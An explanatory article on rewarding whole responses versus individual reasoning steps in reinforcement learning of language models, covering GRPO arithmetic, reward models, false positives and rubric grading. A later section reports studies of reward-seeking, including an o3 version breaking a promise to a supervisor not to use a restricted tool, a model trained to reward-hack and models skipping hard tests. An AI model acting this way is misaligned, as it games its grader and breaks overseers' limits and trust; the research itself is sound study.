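# Whole-response rewards and step-level credit: what each teaches a model about its reasoning

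## What is the difference between grading a response and grading its steps?

Whole-response rewards and step-level credit are two ways to train a language model by scoring what it writes. A whole-response reward is one number for the complete response, while step-level credit is a separate number for each step of the reasoning. Developers use them mostly for multi-step work, such as mathematics and programming, where a response can go wrong partway through or reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

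### How a model learns from a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far. It then samples one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps form the reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to each line. A model with a trace checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

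Reinforcement learning begins after the model has learned the patterns of a very large body of text. The model writes responses to a question, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) gives each one a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token or step. A rollout is a continuation sampled from the policy, ending in a final answer. It can start from the question alone or from partway through a response, and two rollouts from the same point usually differ.

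The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the core of the update in one line:

change in weights ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

The weights are the model's adjustable numbers. The state s is the question plus the text so far, the action a is the next token, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that token. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. Ψ is the score. Training makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ψ is usually an advantage, which is how much better a response or step did than the policy's average from the same starting point.

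Ψ is the only term in that line that reflects a judgement of quality, so the value each token gets matters a great deal. Zhang (2026) points out in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that common whole-response methods give every token the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces or discourages a brilliant line and a blunder equally if they appear in the same response, which may run from about 500 tokens for an easy word problem to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

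### Four responses to one sum

A small example will serve throughout. Four pens cost 3 pounds each, and the shop takes 2 pounds off the total. The right answer is 10 pounds. Four responses come back:

| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Mark for the final answer | Marks for steps, up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 − 2 = 10 | right | right, right |
| B | 4 × 3 = 14 | 14 − 4 = 10 | right | wrong |
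| C | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 − 2 = 9 | wrong | right, wrong |
| D | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 − 2 = 5 | wrong | wrong |

Grading by final answer gives A the same grade as B, and C the same grade as D. Grading by steps groups B with D, because both go wrong in the first line, and gives C credit for its first line. D's first line is correct arithmetic, but it adds the number of pens to the price, which does not give the cost. A step is correct when it is valid given what comes before it, including the question.

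The convention of stopping at the first error comes from two early studies. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, then labelled every earlier step correct and that step and all later ones incorrect, because each label recorded whether the steps *so far* were sound. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave no labels after the first wrong step. D's second line, a correct subtraction from a meaningless 7, would be labelled incorrect under the 2022 rule and left unlabelled under the 2023 rule.

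Lightman and colleagues chose their rule partly to keep the comparison with final-answer marking fair. They argue that for a correct solution, both kinds of marking show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and step marks also show where it is. They acknowledge that this argument does not cover responses like B, which reach the right final answer through unsound reasoning. These are false positives, and a program that checks only the answer will mark them as correct.

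Uesato and colleagues give a real example of a false positive, from a model they had trained on final answers alone. The problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get 12, which is the right answer. The researchers measured such cases with trace error, the share of right-answer responses that contain at least one wrong step. Of the pen responses, A and B have the right answer and B has a wrong step, so trace error is 50%. They left out wrong-answer responses because anyone with the answer key can filter those out, but not false positives.

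### What the grader inspects, and where the number goes

Researchers usually present grading a response and grading its steps as two alternatives. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) contrasts rewarding each correct step with rewarding the correct final answer. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two signals, makes a similar distinction between a single score for the full response, typically set by the final answer, and a learned score for each step.

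The difference between grading a response and grading its steps involves two separate choices. A developer decides whether the grader inspects the answer or the reasoning, and whether the resulting score applies to the whole response or to each step, and all four combinations exist.

| | One number for the whole response | A number for each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader inspects the final answer** | A program checks the last line: 10 earns 1, anything else earns 0 | A program samples rollouts from the end of each step and scores the step by how many reach 10 |
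| **Grader inspects the reasoning** | An examiner reads a whole proof and gives it one grade | A person marks each line right or wrong |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model by rewarding correct final answers. The prompt template had the model write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program compared the answer with the known solution, or ran submitted code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, depended only on whether the tags were in place. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Training on answers that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

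*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes step scores from final answers. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates that potential by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. Each step gets its own score without any person or machine judging what the step says.

DeepSeek later did the opposite for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade entire proofs, giving 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic holds but details are missing or slightly wrong, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The grader checks the reasoning, but the proof-writing model receives only one grade for the whole proof.

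Human marks on each step are what Lightman and colleagues collected, about 800,000 of them across 75,000 solutions.

Much of the debate compares only two methods, checking the final answer and having people score each step. These methods differ both in what is judged and in where the scores are assigned. If the model trained on step scores reasons better, the experiment cannot show whether it improved because someone read the reasoning or because the scores were attached to individual steps. Uesato and colleagues came close to this point in 2022, when they noted that a person evaluating intermediate steps could judge the steps themselves or defer to the final outcome.

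The vocabulary adds to the confusion. An "outcome reward" can measure something other than whether the final answer is correct. In the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, an outcome model's score may stand for final-answer correctness, human preference, task-specific quality or a judge's grade. A "process reward" can be a single number for a whole response, even when the grader checks every step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) defines its total process reward as the proportion of correct steps, which would give response C a score of one half.

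Grading steps also requires a definition of a "step", and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the choice non-trivial. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, then split the text at the line breaks. Other researchers merge neighbouring lines or treat each token as a step. A 30,000-token trace with false starts and second thoughts has no boundaries as obvious as the one between the two steps in each pens response.

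### Outcome and process reward models

Checking answers requires an answer key, and human marking is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model to imitate the grader. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to predict whether a response is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a response.

ORMs and PRMs usually learn in the same way. The reward model outputs a probability r that the label is "correct", the true label y is 1 or 0, and training minimises −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which is small when r is close to y. For a PRM, this loss is summed over the steps, each with its own label. An ORM can also produce a number at every step or token, as it did in the work of Uesato and of Lightman, but every number has the same target, which is whether the final answer is correct. In an ORM's training data, B's "4 × 3 = 14" is therefore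 labelled "correct" and C's "4 × 3 = 12" is labelled "incorrect", the reverse of the labels in a PRM's training data when humans mark the steps.

A developer can use a PRM without giving step-level credit. Lightman and colleagues never used theirs to train the model that wrote the solutions. They sampled many solutions per problem and picked the one that the PRM rated highest. To get one score per solution, they multiplied the step scores together. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score instead. With step scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the first method gives 0.18 and the second gives 0.2. Either result could serve as a whole-response reward. The policy receives step-level credit only when the training update uses separate step scores.

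### A correct step and a useful step

A step's score can measure its correctness or its value. A step is correct if it follows from the question and the lines before it. Its value is the chance of reaching the right final answer from the point where the step ends. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make this distinction between models that judge the current step and models that predict future success.

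A valid step may do nothing to help reach the answer, and an invalid step can still lead to it. Someone working out the price of some pens could write "four pens are two pairs of pens", which is valid but doesn't help them find the price. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark a step positive if it was correct and made progress, and neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify but made no progress. In an early phase, when annotators built solutions one step at a time, some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. On a hard problem, a valid step can also have a value near zero because the policy is too weak to complete the solution.

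Conversely, a later step can repair a wrong one. Suppose a model has written "4 × 3 = 14" and a program samples eight rollouts from there. In two of them, the model corrects the result to 12 and arrives at 10, so the step has a value of 0.25 even though it is false. A stronger model might correct the error every time, which would raise the value of the same step to 1. Value, unlike correctness, therefore depends on which model continues the solution. A wrong step can also lead to the right answer without being corrected, as in B, where the second error cancels the first and the result is 10.

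This is why labels computed from rollouts only approximate a reader's judgement. Zhang and colleagues observe that the model completing the solution may reach correct answers from incorrect steps and incorrect answers from correct ones. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that such estimates can drift from the intrinsic correctness of the steps. Human labels can also mix correctness with value. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, which is a test of correctness, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it, which is a test of value.

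A step's value is the policy's chance of success after writing it, while its credit, or advantage, is how much the step changed that chance. If the policy solves the pens problem in 80% of rollouts from the bare question and in 90% after writing "4 × 3 = 12", the step has a value of 0.9 but an advantage of only 0.1.

### Why the choice matters

On a problem with an answer key, a response like B does harm mainly because people read the traces. A student who asks for help with the pens needs the method, and Uesato and colleagues note that in teaching, an answer without an understandable explanation may confuse more than it explains. They also hope that readable reasoning will help people notice when a system gets good results by deceptive means. They caution that the written steps need not match the computation inside the network, and this applies to every experiment on traces.

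Developers disagree about how far to steer a model's reasoning. OpenAI argued in 2023 that rewarding steps directly trains the model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning in its first R1 model unconstrained, hypothesizing that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model can discover. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them.

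Many tasks also have no final answer to check. In a proof, for example, the statement to be proved is known from the start, so the grader has to assess the derivation. Lightman and colleagues used problems whose answers a program could nearly always check, but they expected that this would not be possible in more complex domains. A grader in those domains has to read the reasoning, whether it gives one score for the whole response or a score for each step.

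## What does one score per response change in the model?

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and many later RLVR systems use the same algorithm or a close variant. GRPO uses one score per response to change the probability of every token in that response. It compares each score with the scores of other responses the policy generated for the same question, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate the expected score.

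### The update on the four pens responses

One round of GRPO on the pens problem goes like this:

1. The policy samples a group of responses to the question: A, B, C and D.
2. The grader checks each final answer and gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.5, which leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.5. The results, +1, +1, −1 and −1, are the advantages.
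5. It multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token by the advantage of the response that contains the token, then averages over the group.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the last step, slightly simplified, as

change in weights ∝ (1/G) Σᵢ Âᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

where q is the question, yᵢ is one of the G responses and Âᵢ is its advantage. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is why a single Âᵢ reaches all of them. Full versions of the algorithm also limit how much one update can gain by moving a token's probability.

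Both of B's wrong steps get +1, and C's valid first step gets −1. A and C open with the same line, "4 × 3 = 12", so the +1 from A and the −1 from C cancel. B's "4 × 3 = 14" is then the only first line with a net positive score. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to 1, so raising the probability of "14" lowers that of "12". Taken alone, this update makes the policy slightly more likely to get 4 × 3 wrong.

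### Why good steps can still win

Four responses are a very small sample. Suppose, as before, that the policy solves the pens problem in 80% of rollouts from the bare question and in 90% after writing "4 × 3 = 12". In a large group, the mean reward is then about 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.4, so a right answer scores +0.5 and a wrong answer −2. Responses that open with "4 × 3 = 12" average 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.25. If responses that open with "4 × 3 = 14" reach the right answer only a quarter of the time, they average about −1.4. B still gets a positive score by luck, but most responses with the same first line fail, and their negative scores make that line less likely.

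The +0.25 is the step's advantage, 0.1, divided by the standard deviation, 0.4. On average, the single score for the response gives the first line the same credit as a perfect step-level method would, up to a scaling factor, even though no grader looked at that line.

For later lines the group mean is the wrong point of comparison, because it measures the chance of success from the question rather than from the middle of the response. On average this does no harm, because the error shifts the score of every possible continuation at that point by the same amount, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

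Each response that opens with "4 × 3 = 12" contributes either +0.5 or −2, so the average is noisy. After 36 such responses, it will typically still be off by about 0.125, half the size of the +0.25 effect.

Longer responses make this worse. If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, the chance of success starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1, and each token moves it a little. The squares of those moves add up, on average, to 0.25 (the variance of the reward), however many tokens there are. With T tokens, the typical move per token is therefore at most about 0.5/√T. For a 500-token word problem, that is 2.2 percentage points. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which makes it a third of a percentage point. The number of responses needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of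 its size, so here it grows in proportion to length.

In real traces, most tokens are almost fully determined by the tokens before them, and a few decide the result. A single score for the whole response doesn't distinguish those few from the rest.

The problem is worse for agents, which act through tools over many turns. According to Zhang, a task takes from 10 to more than 100 turns, and the total routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one software-repair set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of a bad tool call on the third turn, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the bad call. Zhang considers equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter responses, and counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that distribute credit more finely.

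### When answer-only rewards favour correct traces

Wen and colleagues apply the same averaging to whole traces, counting a trace as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of the policy's traces that are correct, a the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and b the chance that an incorrect trace does. They assume that a is greater than b, because a model trained on a vast body of text will usually follow sound reasoning to its conclusion. They also assume that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable, and that its rewards are not all the same.

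The mean reward m is then

m = pa + (1 − p)b

Subtracting m from the average reward of each kind of trace, and dividing by the standard deviation s, gives the expected advantages:

correct traces: (a − m)/s = (1 − p)(a − b)/s

incorrect traces: (b − m)/s = −p(a − b)/s

Each reward is 0 or 1, so s = √(m(1 − m)). If a is greater than b, the first line is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises the share of correct traces, even though the grader doesn't check the traces.

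Suppose 30% of traces are correct, and that correct traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect ones 20% of the time. Then m is 0.41 and s is about 0.49. Correct traces have an expected advantage of about +1.00 and incorrect ones about −0.43.

Wen and colleagues expect the effect to reinforce itself for a while. As the model improves, a should rise and b should fall, widening the gap between them. As p approaches 1, the factor (1 − p) shrinks the advantage of a correct trace towards zero and training settles. They also tested the prediction on trained models and found that correct reasoning became more frequent from early in training.

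The theorem is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Wen and colleagues draw. They argue that RLVR differs in principle from older reinforcement learning, such as learning to play Go, because it reinforces rigorous logic and not just high-scoring actions. But the update has no term for logic, and the result depends entirely on the assumption that a exceeds b. If a equals b, both expected advantages are zero and the update no longer favours correct reasoning. A question that the model can answer from memory comes close to this case, because the final answer will be right however poor the trace is.

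Even when the gap is large, b is an average over very different mistakes. In the example, 41 responses in 100 have the right answer, and 14 of them are false positives. All 41 receive the same advantage, about +1.20. Incorrect traces become rarer overall only because another 56 of them reach a wrong answer. Suppose one flawed method reaches the right answer 60% of the time. That is above the group's average of 41%, so the method's expected advantage is about +0.39, and training makes it more common even as incorrect traces in general become rarer.

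### The policy picks an approach before it knows the result

A model can attempt a derivation, but it can't ensure that the derivation will be correct. It can also try something quicker, such as extending a pattern from a few small cases. Suppose it does each half the time. Half of the derivations are sound and reach the right answer, and the rest contain a mistake and reach a wrong one. The shortcut gives the right answer 60% of the time.

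| Kind of response | Share of all responses | Right answers | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation without a slip | 25% | 100% | +0.90 |
| Derivation with a slip | 25% | 0% | −1.11 |
| All attempted derivations | 50% | 50% | −0.10 |
| Shortcut | 50% | 60% | +0.10 |

The assumption of Wen and colleagues holds easily here, since correct traces always reach the right answer and incorrect ones, including shortcuts, reach it 40% of the time. Yet at the point where the response takes one approach or the other, the average update makes the shortcut more likely.

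Training also strengthens the steps within derivations that avoid slips. If this raises the derivations' success rate above 60% while the policy still produces them often enough, training starts to favor derivations. But if they become rare before then, the policy has few left to learn from. The outcome depends on the starting frequencies, the difficulty of the questions and the speed of learning, so the theorem doesn't determine it.

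The shortcut turns up in practice. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* examined activity scheduling and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers, two problems that each have a single best solution a program can verify. RLVR improved scores across several reward designs, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics rather than producing new reasoning.

### Groups that teach nothing, and solutions that disappear

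GRPO changes the model only when responses in the same group earn different rewards. If every response earns 1, or every response earns 0, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. With N responses and a success rate of μ, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ. For groups of eight and a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the chance is just under 8%. The other 92% of groups change nothing, even if their responses contain pages of valid work before a slip near the end. The figures are the same for a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time. In that case, a response like B usually goes uncorrected because every response in its group answered 10.

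A mixed group can do harm of another kind. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied what happens to correct solutions that are too rare to appear in the sample. For the pens, one such solution might spread the discount over the four pens and compute 4 × 2.50 = 10. Let τ be the share of all responses that take this route. The chance that a group is mixed, and so changes the policy, but contains no example of the route is

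(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance of missing the route. The other two remove the cases in which the group misses it but is all right or all wrong. If half of all responses are right and 2% take the rare route, the formula gives:

| Responses per group | Chance of an update that misses the rare route |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

The risk is greatest with medium-sized groups, which developers tend to use because their computing power is limited. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare route.

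Training can lower the probability of correct answers that were not sampled. Plyusov and colleagues analysed a simplified policy that picks from a fixed list of complete answers. When the rewards in a sample outweigh the penalties, the update lowers the scores of all unsampled answers, including the correct ones. The sampled correct answers also gain probability, some of which must come from the other answers. The total probability of being right can therefore rise while the probability of every unsampled correct answer falls. In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, total correct probability rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers.

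*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar result by treating ways of solving a problem as competitors in a population. A method's share of the population shrinks if it does worse than average, which can happen to a correct method that is less general.

The usual test for this kind of loss is pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 sampled responses has the right answer. Plyusov and colleagues found that groups of eight beat groups of two on 2025 AIME problems when the model had one try at each, but did worse on pass@256. To counter this, they multiply all the advantages in a group by (1 − success rate)ᵞ, with γ set in advance. With γ = 1, the advantages are multiplied by a quarter in a group with six right answers out of eight, and by three quarters in a group with two. For a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, this raised average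 pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 without extra compute. It also improved two variants of GRPO by about three to four points each.

It is less clear how much reasoning this preserves. Pass@256 counts a lucky answer as a success, and Wen and colleagues object to such measures for that reason. The weighting depends only on the number of right answers in the group, so it protects a rare right answer equally whether the reasoning behind it is flawed or sound.

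### Habits that travel with reward

None of the arithmetic so far is specific to reasoning. The update strengthens whatever the high-scoring responses have in common, whether or not it caused the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success, here replaced by reward. The experimenters gave each possible action a trait, made the reward depend on a separate, hidden quality, and varied how strongly the trait and the quality were correlated. Traits spread when they correlated positively with reward and declined when they correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no response displayed could not change.

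The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that under GRPO, each batch pushes a behaviour up or down in proportion to the share of responses that show it multiplied by their mean advantage. A behaviour found in 1% of responses with a mean advantage of +1 therefore gets the same push as one found in half of all responses with a mean advantage of only +0.02. The report found that share and mean advantage together predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning better than starting frequency alone did. It also compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

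Attention to the grader could correlate with reward on almost any task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model may learn to skip difficult software tests as a fixed reflex, without any representation of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

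The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents written in the style of news articles, textbooks and research papers. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python), while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers call the difference between how often the first copy writes comprehensions and how often the second does the grader gap. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have written comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or just because they appeared so often in its training documents.

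They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap trended upward during the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so nearly all of the change came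 from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. The researchers read this as some evidence that the late version's good behaviour may depend on what it thinks will earn reward.

To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, which Redwood considered a weaker case, had a much smaller gap.

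The upward trend in o3 may not be general, since it comes from a single training run and its strength varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR.

Variety in the training tasks might explain when reward-seeking emerges. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes it more likely. To use invented numbers, a trick worth +1 on one task in a hundred averages +0.01 over the whole of training, while working out what the grader checks averages +0.05 if it adds that much on every task. That would fit a difference between o3 and Olmo 3, though the two models differ in many other ways. To make such arguments testable, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait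 Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It is a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures behind a change in how common a trait is.

More training of the same kind may not remove reward-seeking once a model has it. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one can earn identical scores. Their advantages are then equal, as they are for correct and incorrect traces when a equals b, so the update does not reinforce one more than the other.

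## Does rewarding only the final answer produce sound reasoning?

In 2025 DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by rewarding right answers and the correct use of tags. Training started from a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

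The traces also changed, although nobody had rewarded any particular way of reasoning. They grew steadily longer, and the model began to re-examine its earlier steps and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. In one trace, a partly trained version squares both sides of an equation, continues for several lines, then writes "Wait, wait" and restarts the derivation.

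The GRPO update is enough to explain such habits if responses that include a check reach the right answer more often than those that don't. Wen and colleagues explain the growing length of responses the same way, replacing "correct" and "incorrect" in their theorem with "long" and "short". They suspect that this also causes "overthinking", writing long traces for simple problems.

R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither fault changes the final answer, so the accuracy reward did nothing to correct them. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

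A long reasoning trace with many checks can still be wrong, and accuracy on AIME measures only whether the final answers are correct. Someone has to read the traces to find out whether the reasoning improved.

### Counting only answers with a correct trace

Wen and colleagues did this because of a dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new. In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR by pass@K, which extends pass@256 to any number of tries K. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with enough tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR makes it find them more often while narrowing its range.

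The lucky answers that Wen and colleagues object to pile up as K grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the trace and the answer are right. With D such responses among G samples, the chance that a random K of them include at least one is

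CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Of the four pens responses, A and B have the right answer but only A has a correct trace. Ordinary pass@2 is therefore 83%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each reasoning trace several times, and the researchers scored the traces under three rules, which required at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts per problem (K) up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended and so could not have been in it.

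The results were weaker on other benchmarks. On two easier sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model soon produced correct traces as well, and the benefit of training was less clear. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

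The AIME result depends on a small judge that the researchers checked by hand on only some of the hardest problems. A lenient judge would help the base model at high K, because one wrongly accepted trace among 1,024 counts a problem as solved, yet the gap still appeared. A judge that wrongly rejected terse traces as incomplete would hurt the base model and could account for part of the gap.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves, reaching about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with more than 50% for the original. They tracked the share of right-answer responses that had a correct trace, which is roughly one minus the trace error that Uesato and colleagues measured. This share rose from the earliest steps on both easy and hard training questions, as their theorem predicts. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial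 fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. By then, most groups of responses to these questions contained only right answers, so GRPO rarely corrected the flaws.

### How flawed traces reach right answers

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by rewarding only its final answers. With 1,024 tries at each problem, the model found the right answer to about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems, but produced a right answer with sound reasoning for only 26.7%. With help from four annotators, the researchers also sorted right answers with unsound reasoning from four mathematics benchmarks into six kinds.

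| Kind of false positive | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out both 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts it for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes down the correct value after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
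| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that maximises its area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are much worse than others. A teacher might take off one mark for a missing check that x is not zero, but the derivation would still hold. A miracle step replaces the derivation. Response B gets the right number by coincidence, because its two mistakes cancel.

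To see where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For AIME, 64 random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of false positive.

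Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised many of these answers from its original training text. They note that their evidence is only correlational and that rough estimation could also contribute. Either way, the model often has some access to the answer before deriving it, and answer-only training reinforces jumping straight to it.

Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake. The researchers gave leading models of 2025 32 questions that their own small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates don't estimate how often the models reason badly in general, because the questions were chosen to elicit correct answers with unsound reasoning.

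### Replacing the answer check with a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues then changed what the reward measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the six kinds of false positive. For example, a rubric discourages miracle steps by requiring an explicit link from each step to the next. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to imitate Gemini's marks. Given the question, the rubric and the whole response, it outputs one mark from 0 to 10. This mark replaced the answer check, and the other training settings stayed the same.

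On AIME 2024, the share of problems solved with sound reasoning within 1,024 tries rose from 26.7% to 62.6% (from about 8 of the 30 problems to about 19). The share with a right answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, rose from about 58% to 84%. Across the evaluations, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations, where there are more chances to make a mistake.

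Each reward in this experiment is a single number for the whole response, so the improvement came from a grader that inspected the reasoning, without step-level credit. It is less clear how much the rubrics contributed. Gemini is far stronger than the model being trained, and its marks might have helped without any rubric. Mang and colleagues did not have the budget to test this.

Gemini also judged whether reasoning was sound in the final evaluation, so it was grading models trained with a reward model that imitated its own marks. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts and found good agreement, with no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The reward model was less reliable, as 17.6% of the responses it gave full marks were still false positives.

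### Training with and without a trace

If a model can reach an answer without its reasoning trace, the trace may contribute nothing to the answer, even when every line is true. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to measure whether the trace contributes anything.

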